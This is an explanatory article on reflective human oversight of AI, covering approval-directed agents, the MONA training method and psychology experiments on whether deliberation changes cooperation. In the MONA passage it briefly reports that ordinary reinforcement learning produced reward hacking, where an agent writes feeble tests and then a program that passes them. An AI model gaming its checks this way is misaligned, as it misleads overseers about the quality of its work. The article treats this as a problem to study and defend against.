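# What experiments on deliberation and cooperation imply for reflective human oversight

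## What is a reflective overseer, and how do experiments make people think more or less?

In AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want, an overseer is a person whose judgment of an AI's actions determines what the AI does or what its developers train it to do. For example, someone who scores a chatbot's answers so that engineers can train the next version on the scores is an overseer. Under some proposals, the AI should act as its overseer would approve after thinking at length, perhaps with help. A judgment reached this way is a reflective verdict. How far to trust reflective verdicts is partly an empirical question. Psychologists and economists have spent two decades testing how extra thinking affects cooperation, generosity and judgments about harm, mostly without AI in mind, and their results bear on what an overseer would conclude after longer thought.

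### An agent that acts on approval

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described a simple version of the idea in a December 2014 essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. For each possible action, the agent estimates the rating its overseer would give "if he considered it at length", and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasted this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever actions lead to some outcome. For example, a goal-directed chess program plays the move that wins, while an approval-directed one plays the move its overseer would think best.

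The drawback is that the agent chooses an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer, so the weaker of the two limits how good the choice can be. The rule uses the overseer's judgment on reflection to raise that limit. The overseer actually rates almost no actions, because the agent predicts what he would say. This hypothetical overseer can think about one decision for far longer than any real person would, and in finer detail (each step of a chess program's search, say, instead of the final move), with computers, assistants and hindsight to help. A forum comment, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, uses the game-playing program AlphaZero as an example. Its quick preference is the move that its neural network proposes at once, and its preference on reflection is the move it would choose after an enormous search through possible continuations.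 Both preferences concern the next move and differ only in the amount of thought behind them.

Christiano suggested that an agent that understands ordinary language could ask how the overseer would rate an action, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Quite small changes in how the overseer uses this scale can change what the agent does. In Christiano's example, the agent gives a bridge a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows for certain whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent drives onto the bridge. If the ratings instead reflect how good or bad the results would be, say 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for a detour and 0 for a collapse, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but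 the agent takes the detour because its rating is higher.

The idea has since moved from essay to experiment. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned it into a training method at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise the sum of its present and future rewards, which lets it discover long plans that no human understands. Their method rewards each action on its own. In a state *s* the agent learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

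r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. That estimate can come from slow and costly judgment, including prediction markets and entire research projects, provided that it does not draw on what the agent's action actually led to. In three test settings the method avoided multi-step cheating that ordinary training produced, such as writing feeble tests for a program and then writing a program that passes them. Farquhar and colleagues expected it to cost some performance. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and had much more capable ones in mind.

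Two obstacles remain in Steven Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA, or iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's scheme for building such agents.) First, an agent may weigh several plans a second, so a learned imitation of the overseer has to rate them, and its ratings can differ from the person's. Second, the overseer cannot judge a plan that rests on concepts he has never encountered. Psychology bears on the first obstacle because a learned overseer has to learn from somebody's judgments. If hasty and considered judgments differ, its designers must choose which it should predict.

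### Can thinking change what the overseer wants?

Christiano saw a danger in his own rule. The question "what would I say if I thought for a very long time?" could have a surprising answer, because thinking harder, or finding oneself inside a thought experiment, might change one's priorities. The overseer might come to care less about the real world, or might convince himself that he lives in a simulation. Christiano considered this a severe problem for another of his proposals, which defined the good through a far stranger process of reflection, but a much milder one here, where the overseer could think for only a few hours. A period that short is close to ordinary life, is easier to predict, and leaves less time for lines of thought that nobody anticipated. One could also specify that the overseer spends it at a desk "under completely normal conditions". Later overseers could gradually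 be given more time and more help.

The reply relies on a guess about psychology, that modest amounts of thinking produce modest changes in values, and the Arbital essay offers no data for it. Some researchers came to believe that ten seconds of deliberation was enough to make people more selfish. If they were right, a few hours of thinking would seem less harmless.

Christiano also expected careless rating to do limited harm, because an apathetic overseer who glances at each proposed action would get a listless agent, and somebody would soon notice. That seems right for apathy, but it is less reassuring when the overseer's priorities change, since the overseer will then see the agent's new behaviour and approve of it.

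### Direction, accuracy and scatter

Reflection can change overseers' ratings without making them worse. Suppose an AI proposes to save a hospital money by closing a ward at night, and a hundred overseers read the plan quickly and give it an average rating of 0.6. After an hour's thought, the average might fall to 0.5, which is a shift in direction. The average might instead stay the same while the overseers get better at telling this plan from plans that would harm patients, which is a gain in accuracy. Or the ratings, which first ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, might now all lie between 0.5 and 0.7, which is a loss of scatter. Any of these changes can happen without the others. Reflection could also increase the scatter if people reason their way to different conclusions.

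In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) built a statistical model of this kind for forecasting. They used data from four years of tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people estimated the probabilities of future events. Their model splits an improvement in forecasts into less bias (systematic error), more information (better use of real signals) and less noise (variation unrelated to the outcome). Noise reduction played a surprising part in the gains from training, teamwork and tracking talented forecasters.

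A forecaster's prediction can be scored because the event either happens or does not, but there is no such score for an overseer's judgment that it would be wrong to close the ward. Experimenters can measure the direction and scatter of moral judgments, but they can measure accuracy only where there is a fact to check. Most of the experiments on cooperation and moral judgment report a direction, such as whether people gave more or less, or approved of harm more or less often. Christiano worried about this kind of effect, but a shift in direction alters an approval-directed agent's choice only if it changes the ratings of some actions more than others. Subtracting 0.1 from the rating of every action would leave the agent's choice the same, while subtracting 0.1 only from actions that sacrifice one person for several others might change it.

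### Games that put a price on cooperation

Economists measure cooperation with games played for real money, usually once and among strangers, so that nobody has reason to build a reputation or fear revenge. The most common in this literature is the public goods game. Four players each receive 40 cents and decide, at the same time, how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among the four, regardless of who gave what. Each cent contributed therefore returns half a cent to every player, so the giver loses half a cent and the other three gain a cent and a half between them.

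| What the players do | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with |
|---|---|---|
| All four give 40 cents | 80 cents | no keepers |
| Three give 40 cents, one gives nothing | 60 cents | 100 cents |
| One gives 40 cents, three give nothing | 20 cents | 60 cents |
| Nobody gives | no givers | 40 cents |

Giving everything costs a player 20 cents compared with giving nothing, no matter what the others do. All the same, four givers end up with twice as much as four keepers. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a review of this research, writes the general case as

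p_i = e − c_i + m(c_1 + ... + c_N),

where p_i is what player *i* takes home, e is the endowment, c_i is that player's contribution, N is the number of players and m is the return to each player from each cent in the pot. The conflict between self and group exists whenever m lies between 1/N and 1. In the example m is 0.5, between 0.25 and 1.

Two other games come up repeatedly. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say.

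### How large is an effect?

Suppose that players who decide quickly give an average of 24 of their 40 cents, and players who decide slowly give 20. The quick players have given 60% of their endowment and the slow ones 50%, a difference of 10 percentage points. In relative terms, the quick players gave 20% more, and press reports tend to use relative figures because they sound bigger. Percentage points are easy to interpret because they convert directly into money, but researchers can't use them to compare a public goods game with a questionnaire on a seven-point scale.

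Researchers use standardised effect sizes for that, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals vary within the groups. If contributions have a standard deviation of 16 cents, the 4-cent difference above gives a d of 0.25. By a loose convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group scores higher than a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. With a d of 0.5, this happens about 64% of the time.

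A small d can still be a noticeable amount of money. In public goods games, many people give everything or nothing, so contributions vary widely and the same difference of 10 percentage points gives a small d. If half the players gave everything and half gave nothing, the standard deviation would be 20 cents and d only 0.2. Estimates of both measures are uncertain, so researchers usually report a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. When the interval for a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no effect.

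### Two kinds of thinking

To test whether thinking changes choices, experimenters need a way to make people think more or less. The rationale comes from dual-process theories, which explain choices as the interplay of two kinds of mental process. Intuition is fast, automatic and needs little effort. Deliberation is slow and effortful, and it relies on working memory, the small store in which people hold a phone number or a half-finished argument.

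The standard illustration comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind first, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The answer is five cents. In the classic version of the theory, intuition produces the answer "ten cents", and deliberation may or may not correct it. Capraro also describes a newer version, in which both the tempting answer and the logical one can arise intuitively, and deliberation resolves the conflict in favour of the logical one.

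Everyone knows which answer careful thought should favour in the bat-and-ball problem, but nobody knows which choice it should favour when a player decides how much of 40 cents to contribute to a group with three strangers. Deliberation might remind the player that the game is anonymous and that keeping the money is safe, or it might draw attention to how much the group could gain. Researchers have to find out by manipulating how people think and observing what they choose. These manipulations act on features that typically accompany intuition, such as speed, and Capraro warns against treating those features as its definition. People can deliberate quickly, and they can also answer slowly because they were rereading the instructions.

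### The experimental tools

Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, compared the tools in a single experiment. They randomly assigned 3,667 online participants in Britain to 18 conditions, with about 200 in each. All participants answered five problems that, like the bat-and-ball problem, have tempting wrong answers. The researchers measured reflection by the number of correct answers. Participants in the two control groups, whose thinking was not manipulated, got 2.24 right on average.

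The most common method is to control how long participants take to answer. Under time pressure, participants saw a timer counting up and the words "Be quick!", with instructions to answer within either ten or five seconds. Under time delay, they could not submit an answer until ten or twenty seconds had passed. The main weakness is that experimenters can enforce a delay but cannot make people hurry. Participants met the ten-second limit on 63% of the problems and the five-second limit on only 30%. Excluding those who were late can bias the comparison, because slow people may differ from fast ones in ways that also affect their choices, and the delay group keeps its slow people. An intention-to-treat analysis is safer because it compares everyone as randomly assigned, including those who answered late, but it dilutes the comparison with people who never felt the pressure. Capraro adds that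 participants can think for as long as they like on the instruction screen before the timer starts, and that ten seconds may be too long to isolate intuition.

Cognitive load occupies working memory without limiting time. Isler and Yilmaz showed participants a three-by-three grid containing four dots for up to five seconds, gave them a problem, and then asked them to pick out the grid from four options. The grid appeared only while participants held down two keys at opposite ends of the keyboard, to stop them from photographing the screen. They picked the right grid 84% of the time. Load can only reduce deliberation, and the memory task may also interfere with the decision in other ways. The effect was small in this study (d = 0.19). When the effect is this weak, null results are hard to interpret because the memory task may have left most people free to think.

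In an induction, experimenters tell people how to think. One group read that many people believe emotion leads to good decisions, then received instructions to rely on emotion rather than reason. Another group read the same text with emotion and reason swapped. An older, related method, the recall task, asks participants to write eight sentences about a time when intuition, or careful reasoning, served them well. Both methods make their purpose obvious. Participants told to use emotion may act out what an emotional person would do, which in a game about sharing probably means being nice. The recall task also requires patience, and in the intuition version 203 people finished and 98 did not.

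Ego depletion experiments rest on the theory that self-control runs down with use. Participants first do something tiring, such as the Stroop task, in which they might see the word "red" in blue ink and have to name the ink color. Then they make the decision being studied, supposedly with less capacity to override their impulses. But the theory is in doubt. Capraro reports that meta-analyses, which pool many studies, found an effect that may be no different from zero after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Defenders answer that the pool includes studies in which nobody checked whether the first task had tired the participants. Until that dispute is settled, a depletion study that finds no change in generosity is weak evidence about how deliberation affects generosity.

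In the two-response design, each person answers the same question twice. In the version that Isler and Yilmaz tested, participants answered under a five-second limit, then saw their answer again, waited at least ten seconds, and confirmed or revised it. This shows which people change their minds, which a comparison between groups cannot do. But people like to appear consistent, and some will keep a first answer that they would not have given after reflection. To check for this, Capraro suggests adding a group that gives only the considered answer.

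The table shows how well the tools worked. It gives the drop in correct answers under each intuitive condition, first against the controls and then against the "reflective" condition that researchers usually compare it with.

| Intuitive condition | Drop from control (d) | Gap to its reflective partner (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-second pressure | 0.38 | 0.37 (ten-second delay) |
| Five-second pressure | 0.46 | 0.48 (twenty-second delay) |
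| Emotion induction | 0.53 | 0.55 (reason induction) |
| Intuition recall | 0.05, not significant | 0.12, not significant (reason recall) |

The two columns are almost identical, so nearly all of the gap between hurried and delayed participants came from the hurrying. The delay had no detectable effect, and telling people to use reason did not help them either. The two-response design showed the same pattern. Second answers were better than first answers (d = 0.51), but no better than those of the controls, who answered once at their own pace. One likely reason is that people already took about 18 seconds per problem when no timing was imposed, so a required ten-second wait slowed hardly anyone down.

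Going by these figures, an experiment that compares time pressure with time delay mostly tests what happens when people think less than they normally would, though researchers have often described it as a test of what more thinking does. A reflective overseer is supposed to think more than people normally do, and the standard tools are weakest at getting people to do that.

Some methods did raise scores above the control level. The most effective was a short course on common errors of judgment, in which participants tried three trick questions, read why the tempting answers were wrong and wrote down what they had learned. Paying 20 pence per correct answer helped a little, as did asking people to justify each answer in writing. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* (Isler et al., 2020), an earlier experiment with 1,748 participants, also found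 that training and justification improved scores, and found no evidence that delay or recall did. Written justification is probably the closest of these methods to what a designer would ask of an overseer. In the larger study, participants who had to justify their answers spent a median of 389 seconds on the five problems, compared with 93 seconds for people who simply answered them, whereas Christiano's overseer would have a few hours for a single problem.

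## Why did some researchers conclude that deliberation makes people less cooperative?

The conclusion goes back mainly to *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012). The paper examined whether people are selfish by default and cooperate only through self-control, or are cooperative by default and become less so when they reflect. It reported ten studies with economic games and concluded that cooperation is intuitive and that reflection can undermine it.

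### The ten studies

In the first study, 212 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, played the 40-cent public goods game once, without time pressure. Those who decided faster gave more. The next four studies found the same pattern in data from laboratory games, including prisoner's dilemmas.

A correlation like this can arise even if speed has no effect on generosity, so the researchers next controlled how long people took to decide. In the sixth study, with 680 participants, some had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait at least ten, and the hurried group gave more. The seventh study repeated the comparison with 211 people in a laboratory, and those under time pressure again contributed more.

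The size of the gap depends on whether the analysis includes people who missed the time limit. Many people under time pressure answered too late, and the researchers left them out of the main comparison. In the timed experiment that other laboratories later repeated, hurried players who met the limit gave about 15 percentage points more of their endowment than delayed players who met theirs. In an intention-to-treat analysis of the same data, which includes the latecomers, the gap is 8.6 points. On an endowment of 40 cents, these gaps are about 6 cents and 3.5 cents.

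The eighth study used recall prompts instead of timing. Some of its 343 participants wrote about a time when intuition had served them well or careful reasoning had served them badly, and the rest wrote about the reverse. People whose prompt favoured intuition gave more. The recall task hardly affected reflection in Isler and Yilmaz's later comparison, so the prompts may have changed what people gave without changing how much they thought.

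### What a fast decision reveals

The studies that only recorded decision times have a deeper problem, which one of the original researchers helped to identify. According to Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, people who set their own pace decide quickly when they feel little conflict and slowly when they are torn. Among 1,454 players of one-shot games, those who gave everything or nothing decided faster than those who gave something in between.

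Whether fast decisions look generous then depends on which extreme is more common. Suppose that, of 100 players, 50 quickly give everything, 20 quickly give nothing, and 30 hesitate and give half. Most of the quick decisions will be generous, so speed will appear to go with cooperation. If 20 give everything and 50 give nothing, speed will appear to go with selfishness, even though the players think the same way as before. Experimenters can cause this reversal by changing the return on contributions.

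This weakens the evidence from the first five of the ten studies and from the tenth, which all relied on decision times, but not the evidence from the timed experiments. Evans and Rand report that pushing people towards intuition changes how much they give on average but not how conflicted they feel, while raising the conflict makes choices less extreme without changing the average. The case for intuitive cooperation therefore rests on the four studies that tried to change how people thought.

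### The social heuristics hypothesis

Rand and his colleagues explain these results with the social heuristics hypothesis, a heuristic being a rule of thumb. In their account, cooperating usually benefits even a selfish person in everyday life, because people deal with the same neighbours and colleagues again and again. Someone who cheats a colleague this week will get no help next week and may get a bad name as well. People therefore keep cooperating until they do it without thinking. They bring this habit into the experiment, so their first impulse is to contribute, even though the game is anonymous and ends after one decision. If they stop to think, they notice that the usual consequences are missing and that contributing loses them money, so some of them keep it.

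Under this hypothesis, deliberation fits the choice to the situation, so it should reduce cooperation only when defecting is better for the player. Evans and Rand call cooperation "pure" when defecting always earns the player more, as in a one-shot public goods game, and "strategic" when cooperating can be the better choice for the player, for example because a partner can return the favour. The hypothesis therefore predicts that extra thought lowers pure cooperation but does not change strategic cooperation. Rand (2016) reported this pattern from a pooled analysis of 67 studies in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*.

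It also predicts whose behaviour deliberation should change. Someone who lives among cheats has learned to defect, and so would keep the money whether deciding by intuition or by deliberation. Someone who has played many one-shot games may have unlearned the habit of contributing, or at least grown wary of it. The last two of the ten studies fit these predictions. In the ninth, recall prompts affected only people who had never played such games. In the tenth, fast decisions were more generous only among people who trusted those they dealt with in daily life, though people who trust others may simply feel less torn about cooperating and so decide faster.

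The hypothesis assumes that people who deliberate usually settle on whatever earns them the most. This doesn't follow from the idea that deliberation helps people fit their choices to the situation, because a player could equally spend the ten seconds working out that full contributions would double everyone's money.

### Trust, experience and a game without a dilemma

*Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) tested the narrower predictions with a timed experiment, in which 963 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk played the same 40-cent game. The pot doubled as usual for about half of the players and grew sixfold for the rest, who therefore got back 1.5 cents for each cent they contributed. In the sixfold game, contributing everything was best for both the player and the group, so under the hypothesis, thinking longer should make no difference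 to contributions.

Players learned of the ten-second limit or delay only when they reached the decision screen, so they could not gain extra time to decide by lingering on the instruction pages. The analysis included the 7.2% who broke the time rule but excluded the 31.6% who later answered incorrectly when asked which contribution would earn the most for the group or for themselves. That left 395 players in the ordinary game and 292 in the sixfold game.

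In the ordinary game, time pressure did not raise contributions overall. Hurried players gave about 1.5 cents less than delayed ones, a difference well within the range of chance. The predicted effect appeared only among players who had never taken part in such a study and whose trust in the people around them was above the median. In that group, time pressure raised contributions by 11.7 cents, or 29% of the endowment.

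Readers can use Rand and Kraft-Todd's published regression to calculate the estimated effect of time pressure at each level of trust, which players reported on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Trust in daily-life partners | Effect on players new to such games | Effect on experienced players |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −9.1 cents | −3.0 cents |
| 5 | +4.0 cents | −1.8 cents |
| 7 | +17.1 cents | −0.7 cents |

The results for trusting newcomers fit the hypothesis, as does the lack of much effect among experienced players. The result for distrustful newcomers does not, because people who defect by habit should keep their money whether or not they have time to think. That estimate deserves little confidence, since few players reported low trust and the calculation assumes that the data follow a straight line. But the estimates that fit the hypothesis also come from small numbers, as only 34 players were new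 to such games, above the median in trust and able to answer the questions about payoffs. Rand and Kraft-Todd called for larger samples.

In the sixfold game, time pressure changed contributions by less than a tenth of a cent. The researchers used this game to rule out a rival explanation, that people who think longer avoid extreme choices. If that were true, delay should lower contributions even here, where giving everything is the selfish choice. The sample gave them a good chance of detecting a gap of 2.9 cents. However, average contributions were around 37 of the 40 cents, according to the regression, so a gap that large would have required nearly every hurried player to give everything. The null result is consistent with the hypothesis, but the test was less demanding than it looks.

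Experience may matter more than trust for oversight. Only 15% of the players in this study were new to games about dividing money, and time pressure had no clear effect on the rest. Hurrying the experienced players did not lower their contributions in the sixfold game, which suggests that they had not formed a new habit of keeping the money. They did trust their first feelings about people slightly less than newcomers did (3.70 against 3.89 on a five-point scale). A person who rates AI actions for a living resembles the experienced players, and may have learned to distrust first impressions long before being asked for a considered verdict.

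### Why a habit of cooperating could evolve

Adam Bear and David Rand put the hypothesis into mathematical form in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). Bear, Kagan and Rand restated and extended the model in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* (2017). Agents meet in pairs, and each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b. With probability p they play a repeated game, where partners can retaliate, and otherwise they play a one-shot game. For simplicity, the model assumes that if one agent defects against a cooperator in a repeated game, both get nothing, whereas two cooperators get b − c each. In a one-shot game, defecting always saves the cost c.

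An agent acting on intuition cannot tell which of the two games it is playing, so it makes the same choice in both. It can find out by deliberating, but how hard that is varies randomly from one encounter to the next, because the agent does not always have time to spare.

Consider first which habit pays when partners cooperate in repeated games. A habit of cooperating earns b − c in the repeated games and wastes c in the one-shot games, so it beats a habit of defecting when

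p(b − c) > (1 − p)c, which simplifies to p > c/b.

If the benefit is 4 and the cost 1, cooperating is the better habit once more than a quarter of encounters are repeated games.

Suppose an agent with this habit has the chance to deliberate. Deliberating gains it nothing if the game turns out to be repeated, because it would have cooperated anyway. If the game turns out to be one-shot, which has probability 1 − p, the agent defects and saves c. Deliberating is therefore worth (1 − p)c on average, and the agent should do it only when the payoff it gives up to deliberate is less than that.

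With p = 0.7 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.3. An agent that can find out which game it is playing by giving up 0.2 in payoff should do so, because it gains 0.1 on average. If it had to give up 0.4, it would lose 0.1 on average, so it should follow its habit. If the amount it must give up is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent deliberates in 30% of its encounters. It cooperates in every repeated game and in 70% of one-shot games. An agent that always deliberated would never cooperate in one-shot games.

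| Share of repeated games (p) | Most the agent will pay to deliberate | Cooperation in one-shot games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |

The table assumes that the population has settled on habitual cooperation. It can also settle on habitual defection, whatever the value of p, because cooperating brings no benefit when every partner defects. Agents in such a population never deliberate, because nothing they could learn about the game would change their choice. So in the 2016 model, selection can favour agents that switch from cooperating to defecting when they deliberate, but never the reverse.

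That asymmetry depends on how the payoff lost by deliberating is distributed. Bear and Rand assumed that every loss within the range was equally likely. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, allowed other distributions and found that agents who defect by habit and switch to cooperation when they deliberate can evolve as well. Such an agent gains from deliberating only if its partner has also deliberated, since a partner acting on habit would defect. The loss therefore has to be small often enough for two deliberating agents to meet regularly.

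Bear and colleagues relaxed two other assumptions, one of which was that agents can't intuitively tell what kind of game they are in. If they can pick up some clues, selection can favour agents that follow those clues, cooperating when the game seems repeated and defecting when it seems one-shot. Deliberation then raises cooperation in repeated games, because it corrects agents who intuitively mistook the game for a one-shot one, but it still lowers cooperation in one-shot games.

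The other change was to allow for mistakes in deliberation. Suppose that an agent that deliberates identifies the game correctly nine times in ten, with p = 0.7, b = 4, c = 1 and deliberation costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Deliberating now saves the cost of cooperating in only nine-tenths of one-shot games, which is worth 0.27. It also leads the agent to defect by mistake in a tenth of repeated games, where it usually forfeits a gain of 3, an expected loss of about 0.21. The threshold for deliberating therefore falls from 0.3 to about 0.06. Once repeated games make up more than three-quarters of encounters, the agent does best never to deliberate.

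These results show that selection could produce the psychology in the hypothesis under the stated assumptions. This makes the experimental findings less puzzling, but experiments are needed to test whether people have that psychology.

### The prediction for overseers

If the hypothesis is right, its strongest implication for oversight is that reflection moves overseers towards whatever serves their own interest in the case at hand. For example, the overseer of the AI that proposes closing a hospital ward at night to save money might be a manager whose bonus depends on savings and whose ratings are confidential. The manager's quick reaction may be to reject the plan, out of a habit of avoiding things that colleagues and patients would resent. After an hour's thought, the manager may realise that nobody will ever trace the rating, and approve the plan.

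The same hour could have the opposite effect if the hospital published the ratings, or if the manager had to work with the ward's nurses for years to come. Careful thought would then reveal reasons to protect the ward that a hasty manager might have missed. In their advice on public policy, Rand and Kraft-Todd similarly recommended that organisations which align private and common interests, through reputation systems or profit sharing, make that alignment obvious to people. In AI oversight, an overseer's pay and accountability could therefore determine the direction in which reflection changes the ratings.

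Privacy is a problem for Christiano's version of the idea, in which the verdict is usually hypothetical. An imagined overseer who thinks alone and expects no one to learn the answer is as anonymous as a player in a one-shot game. But players in a public goods game decide about their own money, so deliberation may uncover a selfish choice. An overseer with no stake in the ward has no such choice to uncover, so the hypothesis gives no reason to expect deliberation to shift the verdict in either direction.

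## Did the cooperation finding survive replication?

The prediction that reflection makes people more self-interested rests largely on experiments in which hurried players gave more than delayed ones. Several laboratories soon failed to reproduce that result. In much larger tests that followed, the estimated average effect of hurrying people was between zero and about three percentage points, compared with 15 points in the original experiment. Much of the original gap probably came from leaving out players who answered late.

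### Twenty-one laboratories repeat the experiment

The largest single test is reported in Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), *Registered Replication Report*. Researchers in 12 countries repeated the laboratory version of the timed experiment from 2012 with 3,596 people aged 18 to 34, most of them students. David Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the plan. In a registered replication, researchers fix the method and analysis before collecting data, and the journal publishes the results however they turn out.

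Each player received $4, or a similar amount in local currency, for one round of the four-person public goods game. Players normally sat in a room with at least 11 others, so they could not tell who was in their group. The ten-second limit and delay were the same as in 2012, except that the team added an on-screen timer at Rand's suggestion.

In the replication's intention-to-treat analysis, which includes the late players, hurried players gave 0.37 percentage points less than delayed players (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86). In the same analysis of the original data, hurried players gave 8.6 points more (−1.84 to 19.00). The original laboratory result was therefore also compatible with no effect in this analysis, and its interval was almost five times as wide. Differences in individual laboratories ranged from −9.36 to 7.87 points, about as much variation as chance alone would produce.

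Bouwmeester and colleagues then repeated the comparison on narrower groups of players.

| Players included | Number | Hurried minus delayed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | −0.37 |
| New to such games | 2,000 | −2.19 |
| Understood the payoffs | 2,304 | −0.64 |
| Obeyed the time rule | 2,276 | +10.37 |
| All three | 792 | +12.34 |

The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that time pressure has a larger effect on newcomers and on people who see that contributing costs them money, but neither group showed a larger effect. Trust also did not matter in the way that Rand and Kraft-Todd's results from a small group of trusting newcomers had suggested. Across all players, each extra step on the trust scale changed the effect of time pressure by −0.14 points, with an interval from −1.38 to 1.09. Among newcomers who understood the game and kept to the time rule, more trust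 went with a smaller effect of time pressure, but that estimate is very uncertain.

In the replication, a gap appeared only when the analysis excluded people who broke the time rule. The 2012 paper also excluded them, and the gap was 15.31 points there, compared with 10.37 in the replication. Anyone who accepts the original method could therefore call the replication a success.

### How excluding slow players creates a gap

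Only 34.1% of the hurried players met the ten-second limit, whereas 92.5% of the delayed players waited as instructed. Excluding players who didn't follow the timing instructions therefore removes most of the hurried group but few of the delayed group.

Suppose time pressure has no effect on giving, and every group of 100 people contains 60 quick people, who give 60% of their money, and 40 slow people, who give 40%. The hurried and delayed groups then both give an average of 52%. The 40 slow people in the hurried group miss the time limit, so the experimenter drops them, and the remaining 60 give an average of 60%. The slow people in the delayed group have no trouble waiting, so they stay, and that group's average remains 52%. Dropping slow people from only the hurried group creates a gap of eight percentage points, even though time pressure had no effect.

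With compliance as low as 34%, a modest difference between quick and slow people is enough to produce the entire 10.37-point gap. This happens if the quick third give about 16 points more than everyone else and the others are dropped from the hurried group.

The University of Copenhagen results closely follow this pattern. The 107 hurried players gave 53.5% on average, 7.5 points less than the 61.0% given by the 109 delayed players. Only 42 of the hurried players met the time limit, and they gave 73.3%, so the 65 who were late gave about 41%. When those 65 and the nine delayed players who answered too early are excluded, the hurried players gave 13.3 points more than the delayed players.

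Defenders of the exclusion reply that late players never felt the pressure, so including them dilutes its effect. This is a fair objection to intention-to-treat analysis in general, but dilution would not hide an effect as large as 10.37 points. If time pressure had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34.1% who met the limit and had done nothing to the rest, the gap among all players should have been about 3.5 points, or 2.8 after allowing for the delayed players who answered early. Both figures are above the interval's upper bound of 1.86.

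Bouwmeester and colleagues argue that if the gap among compliant players is a real effect and the overall gap is zero, time pressure must have made the late players less generous. The late players would have to have deliberated even more than the players told to wait. That is hard to believe, because the late players were generally not very late. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, hurried players took 11 to 16 seconds on average and delayed players took 22 to 34.

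In a published reply quoted by Medical Xpress (2017), Rand accepted that the missing overall effect raised "important questions" about whether time pressure causes cooperation. He thought the results fitted both a causal effect and selection bias, and offered further analyses in favour of a causal effect. Both explanations could also be partly right. If time pressure raised contributions by five points among those who actually hurried, and selection bias accounted for the rest of the gap, the overall difference would still fall inside the replication's interval.

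### Why quick choices are a poor guide to intuition

Dropping slow players creates this kind of selection bias only if quick people are more generous than slow ones for reasons other than intuition. Evans and Rand's account of decision conflict provides one such reason, at least in games where most people find contributing attractive. Bouwmeester and colleagues warn that the bias could vary with how appealing cooperation is, citing related work that includes a 2015 paper by Ian Krajbich, Björn Bartling, Todd Hare and Ernst Fehr.

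Where most people prefer to keep their money, dropping slow players should therefore make time pressure look as if it causes selfishness. In *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments*, Capraro and Cococcioni (2015) recruited 949 people from a setting where cooperation is uncommon. Among everyone who passed the comprehension questions, hurried participants gave 27.93% of their money and delayed ones gave 28.57%. Among those who obeyed the time rule, the figures were 26.11% and 29.02%. The gap widened from 0.6 to 2.9 points, as predicted, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance.

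Mistakes can also make quick decisions look generous. In an ordinary public goods game the selfish choice is to give nothing, so any mistake counts as a contribution. If 100 hurried players all mean to keep everything, but 20 of them misread the screen and choose an amount at random, those 20 give half their money on average and the group as a whole gives 10%. A delayed group with the same intention that made no mistakes would give nothing. In a game where giving everything pays best, the same mistakes would make hurried players look selfish.

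Rand and Kraft-Todd's sixfold game was of that kind, and time pressure barely changed contributions. This is evidence against mistakes as the main explanation, but the analysis excluded people who had misunderstood the payoffs, who were the most likely to have made mistakes.

Decision times can also be a poor guide to what people would do with less time. In *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games*, a 2024 study, players took longer to punish others than to cooperate or defect. Punishment still made up about the same share of decisions in sessions with time pressure (6.3%) as in sessions without it (6.5%), whereas a time limit should have reduced it if slowness were a sign of deliberation. An overseer's slow ratings are therefore not necessarily more reflective. Some may concern cases where the arguments are closely balanced, and the overseer might have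 given the same rating in half the time.

### Experiments in which people met the limit

There would be no dispute about late players if nearly everyone kept to the time limit. Soon after the replication, two research groups got nearly everyone to do so, and both reported that hurried people cooperated more.

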